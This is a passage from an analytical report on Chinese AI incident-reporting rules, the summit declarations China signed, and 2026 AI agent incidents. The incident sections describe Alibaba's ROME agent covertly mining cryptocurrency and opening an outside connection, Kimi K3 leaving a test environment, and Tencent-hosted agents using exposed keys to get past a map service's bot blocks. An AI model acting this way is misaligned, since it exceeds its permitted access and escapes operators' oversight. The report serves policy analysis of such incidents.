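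Much of this is ordinary good practice. Publishing a flaw before anyone can repair it helps attackers, as the days after 9 December showed. But it is unusual for the state to receive a report so early. If Alibaba had told MIIT within two days of emailing Apache, the ministry would have known about the flaw a fortnight before the finished repair came out.

### Whether the security services see the reports

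MIIT must share the flaws it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso used membership lists to trace where the flaws can go next. CNCERT gives them to outside partners, which include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and TopSec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. The lists show that the security services have access to reported flaws, but not that anyone used a particular flaw in an attack.

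The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the database's 151 partner companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. They based these figures on the conditions of membership, not on a count of actual submissions. The partners supply these flaws under a separate scheme, so the totals are weak evidence about the 2021 rules.

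Some evidence concerns whether the Chinese state actually uses reported flaws for hacking. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the state security ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could exploit them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and it called the new rules a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states without qualification that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* is more cautious, saying that the system "likely" sustains one of the world's largest stores of usable flaws.

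All of these assessments come from American organisations, and none can show what happened to a flaw after MIIT received it. It is well established that the security services can see such reports, and they probably use some of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no sign that Chinese state hackers had exploited the Log4j flaw before 9 December, but this does not settle whether the services use these reports, because Alibaba had not yet told the ministry about the flaw.

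A Chinese AI model that was very good at finding software flaws would give Beijing the same choice on a larger scale. Suppose a company tested such a model and it found hundreds of unpublished flaws in foreign software. The company could legally warn each maker. If it also reported the flaws to MIIT, as the rules encourage, the security services might be able to use them to enter foreign networks until the makers fixed them. Telling Washington about the model would then mean giving up some of that access.

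### An escaped agent under the present rules

Suppose the engineers in the runaway-agent example notice the strange traffic at eight in the morning. Their company would have to consider the incident-reporting measures that the internet regulator, the CAC, brought into force on 1 November 2025. China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025) says the measures apply to Chinese and foreign companies that build or operate networks in China. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), older laws already contained the main reporting duties, and the measures fill in the details.

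The company must first decide whether it has had an incident. DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has negative effects on "the nation, society, and economy". Software defects and human error count as causes. An agent that damaged the company's own systems while escaping would probably qualify. If the only visible harm was to a server in Frankfurt, a manager looking for a reason not to report could argue that China had not been harmed.

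If the company does have to report the incident, it has only hours to do so. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) explains that the duties depend on the incident's severity. ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025) gives the limit as one hour for operators of critical infrastructure and four hours for everyone else, which would include most AI companies. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) instead gives it as one hour for serious incidents at any operator and 30 minutes for the most serious ones. The 30-minute limit may apply only to officials who pass reports to higher authorities.

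Either way, China's deadlines are shorter than the Western ones that Zhang and colleagues describe. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI sets a deadline of two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours when an AI incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

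In answers to reporters published on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the CAC said it wants such fast reports because they stop harm from spreading and prevent "adverse social influence" (不良社会影响). The first reason would apply in any country, but the second suggests that the CAC is also thinking about public opinion.

The table sets out what these measures and some related Chinese rules and guidelines mean for notice abroad.

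| Rule | What it asks for inside China | Notice abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rules, 2021 | Makers file flaws in their products within two days | Restricts it: finders may give unpublished flaws only to the maker |
| Incident-reporting measures, 2025 | Network operators report serious incidents within hours | Does not require it: reports go to Chinese authorities |
| AI entry in the national emergency plan, February 2025 | "Mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents | Neither requires nor restricts it |
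| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Companies monitor their models and prepare for incidents at four levels of severity | Does not require it: the advice is for companies |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Developers get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Does not require it: the duties concern the developer's own systems |

These provisions neither require nor forbid Beijing to tell another government about an escaped agent. Their restrictions apply to companies and researchers. China's Data Security Law also requires a company to get official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign police force or court.

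Under the vulnerability rules, the company could still send the German hosting firm the addresses of the rented servers by itself that morning, because an address is not a software flaw. If the agent had got in through an unpublished flaw in another company's software, the engineers could describe the flaw to that software's maker, but not to the hosting firm or the German government.

The exception for makers would be much less useful if the flaw were in the agent itself or its sandbox, because the maker would then be the Chinese company. If regulators treated the agent as a network product, the engineers could not legally explain the flaw to anyone abroad until it became public, and any detailed warning would have to come from Beijing.

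### The notice about Claude Code

Beijing has been quick to publicise a problem with an American AI product. On 8 July 2026, MIIT's vulnerability database posted a warning on WeChat about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports the accusation that a hidden monitoring mechanism could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. The warning advised users to remove the affected versions, released between April and late June, or install a newer one.

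Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it had put hidden code in Claude Code to track where users were, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). But the company rejected the word "backdoor". It described the code as an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and the distillation of its models (Quartz, 2026). It also said that people in China were never supposed to be using the program.

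eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* adds that no public independent audit has shown that the code could take control of a computer or steal a user's programs. Descriptions of it mention checks of time zones, proxy addresses and identifiers linked to Chinese companies and AI laboratories. Users had reason to object to hidden tracking, but the evidence does not support the more alarming meanings of "backdoor".

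The notice was easy to issue, so it is a poor comparison with the silence about Chinese accidents. Anthropic had already admitted to the code and released versions without it, so the warning revealed nothing new, and any embarrassment fell on an American company. The notice was also addressed to users in China. A fair test would be whether the database carries equally prominent warnings about Chinese AI tools.

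The notice shows that MIIT can publish a warning when it wants to. Cary and Del Rosso found in 2023 that this database did not publish the flaws it received. If that is still normal practice, someone decided to treat Claude Code differently.

### Control or early warning

These rules can be read as letting Beijing collect news of dangers and choose what to release. Chinese policy had been moving that way for some years. In 2017, the police ministry stopped Chinese experts from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, where they had won large prizes for revealing flaws. That year, the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

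Cary and Del Rosso found a possible effect of the 2021 rules in CNCERT's public database. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso suspect MIIT was not passing reports on to the manufacturers. They also think CNCERT had begun waiting for fixes before publishing flaws, which could explain part of the drop without any plan to hoard them.

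The opposing reading is that a government cannot warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. The CAC points out that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India also require companies to report cyber incidents. Even Cary and Del Rosso, who are very critical of the Chinese system, think it probably makes attacks on Chinese networks easier to detect. A four-hour deadline is also a sensible remedy for the kind of delay seen during the SARS and COVID-19 outbreaks, when news was slow to reach Beijing partly because local officials and hospitals did not pass it on.

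Both readings are right about part of the system. In the earlier hypothetical, 60 per cent of serious AI incidents reach China's leaders in time and the leaders warn other states about half of those, so foreign governments hear of 30 per cent. If strict reporting rules raised the 60 per cent to 90, foreign governments would hear of 45 per cent.

But that assumes the leaders remain equally willing to warn, and the rules could make them less willing. In 2003 and 2020, they admitted more after outsiders had already spoken. If engineers stop telling foreigners what they know, foreign governments are less likely to discover an incident themselves, so the leaders risk less by staying silent. In the decision model's example of a severe, hard-to-trace incident, leaders narrowly preferred to warn when the chance of discovery was 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, they would stay silent, because the benefits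 of warning come to 32 and the benefits of silence to 36.

A reporting system works better as a warning system when the government receiving the reports has a duty to pass the news on. The International Health Regulations impose such a duty for disease. China's domestic rules do not, but this is no sign of unusual secrecy, because few countries have good arrangements even for collecting reports of AI incidents. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. They also found clear gaps in cross-border information sharing.

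Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to coordinate incident reporting and respond jointly. Their report does not represent any government's position, but its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, one of the institutes that oversee MIIT's vulnerability database.

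## The AI safety declarations China has signed and what they commit it to

China's domestic rules let its leaders decide whether to warn other states, so a duty to warn would have to come from an international agreement. Between 2023 and 2026, governments adopted AI declarations at four summits, in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China joined every declaration except Seoul's. None of the declarations is binding, and none requires a government to tell another about an AI incident.

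### What governments agreed at the summits

Countries at the Bletchley Park summit in England "agreed to" a declaration on 1 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China, as parties. The parties warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible catastrophic harm. They agreed that many AI risks are international by nature and resolved to work together to identify them.

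The governments at Bletchley went no further on disclosure than encouraging "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure, monitor and limit dangerous capabilities. They did not ask anyone to report incidents. A Chinese company could publish an excellent safety plan, later lose control of an agent and tell nobody, and still have done what the governments encouraged.

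The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, and China was not a party to any of them. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The third text was the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Chinese officials, academics and companies did take part in the summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

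The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) comes closer than any other summit text to describing the runaway agent. Ministers recognised a severe risk from models that can evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to share "best practices and evaluation datasets" through their AI safety institutes. An evaluation dataset is a collection of test problems, which would not help anyone in Frankfurt find a rogue server. China did not join the statement, but joining would not have obliged it to report incidents.

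China's reasons for staying out are unclear. One possible reason is that it had no counterpart to the AI safety institutes until CnAISDA launched nine months later. Another is that ministers accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models developed in their countries, and Beijing may not have wanted outsiders to test Chinese ones. Both explanations are guesses. However, the UK government counted companies from China among the 16 that signed a separate set of safety commitments at Seoul. Those companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, which again are plans, among other things.

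In Paris in February 2025, China and 57 other countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States refused to sign. The statement deals mainly with access to AI, its effect on jobs and its energy use. On safety, the signatories noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul and promised more work on transparency, but did not say what they would tell each other or when. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, soon cited analysts who thought the American refusal made Xi Jinping's own proposal for governing AI more relevant.

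China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as non-binding and reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it. The text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is the weakest of the four declarations on safety and does not contain the word "risk". Governments observed that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important, and recognised a "voluntary and non-binding" platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and best practices. They also promised to respect national sovereignty, which a government could cite as a reason for not telling other states about an accident.

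The number of governments signing roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, while the warnings about catastrophe disappeared. India and its guests wanted to talk about development, and China, which presents itself as a champion of poorer countries, had good reason to agree.

### China's own proposals

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. It is a statement of principles that does not bind any country, including China. In it, Beijing asks countries to exchange more information about governing AI and to keep the technology under human control. Beijing also objects to countries using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold others back, plainly referring to the United States.

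China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (Geopolitechs, 2025). The plan is also non-binding, but it contains the most relevant passage in any of these documents, which calls for countries to share information about AI risks and threats and to develop emergency responses to them. A foreign diplomat could fairly quote this to Beijing after an incident, but could not say that China had broken a promise, because the plan does not specify what counts as a threat, who should be told or how soon.

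A year later, the proposed organisation, WAICO, was founded in Shanghai. DW reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Brazil, along with a dozen Asian and ten African states. WAICO could one day receive reports of AI incidents and pass them on, as the World Health Organization does for outbreaks, but Beijing has so far announced no such role for it. If the runaway agent reached servers in Brazil, Brazilian officials could at least ask questions in WAICO, an option German officials would lack because Germany did not sign.

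Xi opened the 2026 conference on 17 July. He asked countries to set up "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In the summary, China makes one specific offer of a warning system. It will let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI tool that forecasts dangerous weather.

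Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the Chinese version of Xi's speech refers to "loss of control" (失控), his first known mention of that danger specifically for AI. In January he had raised it before the Politburo about future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that Xi means quite what Western safety researchers mean by the term. A party essay published the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as a matter of preserving human judgement and power.

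In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published a much starker essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said he had not seen such strong language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so the essay was probably not written only to please foreign readers. Even so, its warning is about the danger of AI, and leaders who took that danger seriously might respond by tightening control at home.

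### The safety framework

The most detailed Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has revised every September since 2024. The law firm Haynes Boone called the first version non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. TC260, as a standards committee, also cannot make promises to foreign governments.

The framework is better evidence of what Chinese specialists fear. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In version 3.0, TC260 goes further and describes agents that form the intention to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task, then carry out the attack by themselves. It says that in serious cases this could cause large cyber incidents without warning (无预警). The committee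 also wants researchers to study common international rules for catastrophic AI risks.

TC260 has changed its principle on international cooperation. In *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, it wanted "best practices shared worldwide". In version 3.0, it gives WAICO a leading role and asks countries to align their strategies, rules and standards. Neither version of the principle mentions telling another country about an incident. In the next principle of version 3.0, on loss of control, TC260 calls for international consensus and then repeats Xi's list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word.

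That placement leaves open whether the warnings are meant for foreigners. Most of the evidence suggests a domestic system. Xi used nearly the same list in April 2025, when he told Chinese officials to prepare for AI incidents. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told Chinese state media in September 2026 that industry bodies could pass incident notices to security companies and organisations that use AI, but did not mention foreign recipients. The main evidence for an international system is the Action Plan, in which Beijing called on the whole world to share information about threats.

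A domestic system would still help other countries a little, because China's leaders can only pass on warnings that reach them. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release. If so, Beijing would more often learn about dangerous capabilities early, and could then choose whether to tell other countries.

### Whether a signature makes a warning more likely

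The optimistic argument starts with the damage that concealment would do to China's prestige. Xi has now spoken personally about AI risk to foreign leaders, and China hosts an organisation meant to help govern the technology. Its leadership therefore has more to lose than one that never claimed to care about AI safety. If it came out that Beijing had known about an escaped Chinese AI agent for three days and said nothing, the leadership would look careless and dishonest.

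This argument is sensible, but prestige can also discourage disclosure. A government that claims to keep AI "secure and controllable" will find it more embarrassing to admit that an agent escaped. In the decision model, prestige therefore raises both L, the extra penalty for being caught hiding an incident, and C, the harm to the government from others knowing about it at all.

Suppose prestige adds five points to both L and C. For the severe, hard-to-trace incident, L rises from 20 to 25 and C from 40 to 45. The benefits of warning rise from 34 to 35, but the benefits of silence rise from 32 to 36, so leaders who had narrowly preferred to warn now stay silent. Silence gains more because leaders incur L only if they are caught, which has a 20 per cent chance, and avoid C in the other 80 per cent of cases. When prestige adds equally to both, it favours warning only if the chance of discovery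 is above one half. At 20 per cent, it would have to add more than four times as much to L as to C.

China might well tell other states about a dangerous AI incident. Many foreign governments would forgive an accident but resent a lie, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted to accidents of their own. Xi's speeches have probably made a warning more likely when an incident is easy to trace. But nobody knows what share of governments would react this way, so it would be unwise to assume the speeches have had the same effect when an incident is hard to trace.

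Signing also requires very little of a government. A promise is evidence of a government's intentions only if a government with other intentions would have refused to make it. A government that meant to hide every AI accident could have endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations without changing its plans. For the same reason, China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement doesn't show that it intends to hide accidents, since most of the world's governments did not sign the statement and few of them were planning to hide any.

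Declarations can still matter inside a government, though less than a clear rule such as the health regulations' requirement to report H7N9 bird flu. An official who wanted to warn Germany about an escaped AI agent could cite Xi on early warning and the Action Plan on sharing information. A colleague from the Ministry of State Security could answer that Xi was talking about systems at home. The colleague could add that the same speech criticised countries for putting their own security above that of others, and that Washington would surely do this with anything it learned. Neither official could point to a rule that settled the matter. Even a rule would not guarantee a prompt warning, since the same health regulations applied in January 2020, when China was slow to share information about COVID-19.

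### Safety talk as a means to influence

Many foreign analysts think Beijing talks about AI safety largely to gain influence. Schaefer sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, writes that China is openly recruiting friends outside the West. She doubts anyone will believe China would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences. PBS reported that Xi also used his speech to criticise American limits on sharing technology.

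The safety framework supports this view more directly than the speech does. TC260's list of AI safety risks includes countries that use export controls to block the global supply of chips and software, placed between faulty software components and agents that misuse their permissions. The list therefore treats American policy as a safety hazard. Losing access to chips hurts Chinese companies, but it has little to do with whether an AI system is safe.

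Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote when Chinese models lagged behind. As those models approach the frontier, she says, Beijing has more reason to take the dangers seriously and to show foreign customers and governments that it does. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Either way, China could have a self-interested reason to warn other states, because doing so could help its reputation.

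The technical parts of the framework are also hard to explain as propaganda. A passage on models that rewrite their own shutdown scripts is unlikely to win over a minister whose country has not yet joined WAICO. TC260 wrote such passages mainly for Chinese developers, who have to deal with the problem.

But the campaign against American restrictions gives Beijing a new reason to stay silent. Beijing tells other countries that Washington exaggerates the security risks of Chinese technology. Admitting that a Chinese AI agent had broken into foreign servers would give Washington its best evidence yet for its side of the argument. Chinese diplomats would face questions about it in meetings on export controls for years.

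### What a real duty to warn would need

A binding duty needs a trigger, a deadline, a recipient and some required content. For the runaway agent, one sentence could contain all four:

> If a government learns that an AI system developed or run on its territory is outside its operators' control and may have reached computers in another country, it shall within four hours notify every country that may be affected and an agreed international contact point. The notice shall give the addresses of those computers, the means of access the system used, and any known way to stop the system.

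Loss of control is itself the trigger, even if no harm has been confirmed. Too high a threshold would let serious incidents go unreported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The words "may have reached" would still leave Beijing to judge whether an incident concerned anyone else. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents has the same weakness.

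The four hours start when the government learns of the incident, so officials could not gain time by prolonging an assessment, as they can under the health regulations. Most Chinese companies have up to four hours to report to the authorities, so a warning could take eight hours in all, which is slow for a software incident. But if only the Politburo Standing Committee can approve a warning, even four hours would be difficult to meet, and the leaders would have to authorise someone in advance to send it.

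Each affected country should hear directly, because it has the power to switch off the servers. The contact point is for countries not yet known to be affected. WAICO could serve as the contact point for its members, but a body that includes the United States and the EU would be much more useful.

A warning would not have to include how the company trained the model or what else the model can do. This would limit what China reveals by giving one, though experts might still guess a good deal from how the agent broke in.

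This sentence would not cover a dangerous capability that a company finds in its own laboratory, because no computer abroad is involved. A separate duty could require notice some days before a developer releases the weights of a model with such a capability.

Washington has not accepted a general duty to tell other states about AI incidents either. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for labs to alert federal officials. Hoefer's account concerns American companies reporting to their own government,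 so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why Beijing should promise other countries more than Washington does. The bilateral agreement of September 2026 partly answers that question, but it applies only to the two countries that made it.

The table compares the multilateral texts and China's proposals with the four parts of the draft.

| Text | China's role | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
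|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Agreed to it | None | None | None | Plans for handling dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Did not sign | None, though ministers name self-replication as a severe risk | None | Other countries' AI safety institutes | Best practices and test data |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed it | None | None | None | Tools, benchmarks and best practices |
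| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Wrote it | None | None | Other countries in general | Information about governance |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Wrote it | None | None | None | Information about risks and threats, undefined |
| Safety framework 3.0, principles, 2026 | A Chinese standards committee wrote it | None | None | None | None |
| WAICO, 2026 | Founder and host | None announced | None announced | Possibly WAICO itself | None announced |

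The Action Plan would be the easiest text to turn into a duty, because Beijing has already proposed sharing information about threats and would only have to specify which threats, with whom and how fast. Another government could propose these details and see which ones Chinese negotiators reject. If they objected only to a four-hour deadline, the leaders might want time to meet, whereas refusing to name any trigger for sharing would probably mean they want to decide case by case.

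## Chinese AI incidents of 2026: Alibaba's ROME, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Tencent's agents

China's leaders have no binding duty to warn other states about an AI incident, so it matters how people in China have handled past incidents. Three drew attention in 2026. Researchers linked to Alibaba were training an agent, ROME, when it began to mine cryptocurrency. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left a test environment. Agents run by Tencent, the company behind WeChat, tried thousands of times to get data from a rival's map service. Almost everything the public knows about these incidents came from companies and researchers, not governments.

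### ROME: an incident in the researchers' own paper

ROME is an AI agent that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how the team built it from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team trained it partly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks many times and the training software adjusts it towards whatever scored well.

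Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs contained the commands that had caused the traffic. The agent had diverted the team's processors to mining and, in one case, had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

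There is good evidence that the agent was responsible, but less explanation of why it acted as it did. The team says only that its actions were side effects of training an agent to use tools by itself. The incident fits the definition of loss of control fairly well, because the agent went beyond its limits and the team did not at first realise that it was the cause. The known damage was wasted computing. *Let It Flow* doesn't identify the outside address, so it is unclear whether a computer in another country was involved.

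The researchers found the problem themselves and published it, apparently without outside pressure. They wrote bluntly that current models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They had something to gain from being frank, because the incident explained why they had gone on to build a set of safety training data, one of the contributions they were presenting. A team that has fixed a strange problem can earn credit by describing it, as long as the damage was small.

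Few people seem to have noticed the account, which is on page 15, in a section about training data. Most of the report is about training methods and test scores. The report first appeared in December 2025, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* covered the incident on 7 March 2026. If the first version included the passage, it was public for more than two months before the press covered it. Researchers often revise such papers, though, so the gap may have been shorter. Readers can't work out how long after the incident the account was published, because the team gives the time of day but not the date.

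Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions. Neither the team's account of the incident nor the Axios article mentions a report to any government. A private message might not have appeared in either, but Beijing would have had little reason to write to another state about wasted computing at Alibaba. A foreign security agency could still have learned from page 15 of the paper that this kind of training can produce an agent that opens outside connections unasked, and could have told its own country's laboratories to check for such connections.

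### Kimi K3: somebody else's test

In August 2026, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment. Moonshot developed the model but did not run the test, so this was not a case of a Chinese company losing control of its own agent.

The case therefore provides almost no evidence about secrecy in China. Moonshot and the Chinese government may well have learned of the escape from the Americans, in which case they had no early knowledge to share or hide. Any reply from Moonshot would concern another organisation's experiment, so it might show whether the company takes criticism well, but not whether it would report an escape from its own computers.

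The incident does show that outsiders can discover how a Chinese model behaves without China's help, once they can run it. It also shows that the country where a model is developed may not be the one best placed to warn others. If Kimi K3 had reached computers in Germany, whoever was running the test would have had the records of where it went, and Moonshot would not. The draft duty in the previous section covers systems "developed or run" on a government's territory, so it could apply to both China and the government hosting the test, which would have far more to put in the notice.

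### Tencent: thousands of questions about zoos and parks

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud tried to answer everyday questions about places in China, such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors navigate to. The answers were on Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, where a person could read them on the page. (At Chengdu Zoo, 71 per cent choose the north gate, according to *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.) But Amap tries to keep automated visitors out, and many of the agents it blocked looked for ways around the restrictions. They went through other websites, tried access keys that people had left exposed online, and probed test systems that Alibaba had not meant for the public.

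*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swarmchasers, a group of AI safety researchers, came across the agents in the public records of a web-security service during a hackathon in early October. The group published its first findings on 4 October, while the agents were still active. A message that one agent left afterwards suggested that some of them had read the findings. The researchers then added text to their web page that only an AI agent would see, offering help with looking things up, and several agents wrote to them. On 7 October, one replied that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox, but declined to give more details on security grounds.

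#### How quickly Tencent answered

Tencent made its statement on 16 October, two days after the group's full report and 12 days after the group's first findings. *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026) covered those findings for an American technology site on 7 October. So the agent had named Tencent's sandbox to the researchers nine days before the company publicly confirmed its part.

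Meanwhile, Tencent's position had been coming out informally. 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), a report on the Shanghai news site known in English as Guancha, says the researchers had received no formal answer to the questions they sent Tencent by the time they published. But a person close to the company told them that the agents belonged to a temporary project, now finished, to test how well other developers' models browse the web. The next day, National Business Daily's *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (2026) quoted someone familiar with the matter as saying the agents had done nothing unusual and had not tried to hack anything.

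The official statement, which Tencent's AI unit, Hunyuan, posted on X, conceded slightly more, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report. Hunyuan admitted that agents used in evaluations had behaved in ways it did not intend, but said that its own models were not responsible and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring.

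Tencent had a commercial reason to make its statement, which cleared its Hunyuan models. Downing's article had connected them with the traffic, and they compete with models from Alibaba and ByteDance. Tencent did not say whose models it had been testing. Some of the agents identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but the researchers think this was probably wrong. If these agents had broken into a hospital in Frankfurt, German investigators would have had clues pointing to Tencent and Anthropic, even though the models might have come from another company.

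Nobody outside Tencent knows when its staff first noticed the behaviour. The agents' last recorded activity was four days after the first findings came out, so Tencent may have stopped them because of the publicity, or the project may have ended. There is no evidence that the company tried to stop them and failed, so the case meets only part of the definition of loss of control. Swarmchasers use "rogue" more broadly, for agents that go beyond their intended scope or finish a task in a way nobody intended.

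#### How many attempts there were

Eicher and colleagues report "more than 2,600" attempts to get data from Amap, while The Straits Times and ifeng's *腾讯云声明* (2026), a Chinese news report, give 2,818. The numbers are probably compatible. The researchers had counted 2,599 attempts by 5 October, and the agents continued until 8 October, so 2,818 looks like the later total. That would leave only 219 attempts for the last few days, which is plausible because activity had peaked on 4 October.

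National Business Daily reported a much larger number in its headline, about 35,000, which counts individual requests to Amap. Each attempt could send many requests, and by 5 October the average was about 14 per attempt.

Most of the attempts failed, ending in blank pages, login screens or bot checks. One set of exposed keys did return real data about places, but 观察者网 reports that the researchers found no evidence that the agents had escaped Tencent's sandbox or broken into Amap's internal systems.

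#### Was this the first acknowledgement?

Reuters reported that this was apparently the first known rogue-agent incident that a major Chinese company had acknowledged. Newtalk's *中國人工智慧加入「失控」大軍 騰訊AI被指越界操作* (2026), a Taiwanese report, repeats a broader, mistaken claim from the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao* that no Chinese technology giant had been involved in such a case before. ROME had already misbehaved on Alibaba's cloud, and its developers had reported it months earlier.

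The Reuters version is easier to defend because Tencent's AI unit spoke under its own name, whereas a research team disclosed the ROME incident in a paper and Alibaba did not immediately comment when asked. Reuters may have intended this distinction, or it may not have known about ROME, which its article doesn't mention. A foreign embassy that followed only Chinese companies' announcements would have missed ROME, the more serious of the two incidents.

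### How the Chinese press handled it

The Chinese news outlets National Business Daily and 观察者网 published long accounts of the Tencent case on 15 October, a day before the company's statement. Two days later, 钛媒体 treated it mostly as comedy. Its writer praised the agents' manners, because one had thanked the researchers twice, and judged them gentler than OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which had attacked obstacles directly.

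Beijing News' *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (2026) noted that Tencent had replied on an overseas platform. China blocks that platform, X, so the statement was mainly for foreigners, and most Chinese readers would have learned of it from the press. Beijing News gave its readers a garbled version, writing that Hunyuan had denied the activity came from Tencent Cloud, although the denial was about Hunyuan's models.

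The coverage in National Business Daily, 观察者网 and Beijing News quotes no Chinese regulator and mentions no message to another government. There was no obvious foreign government to notify, because the agents belonged to one Chinese company and the data to another. Alibaba, the victim, declined to comment.

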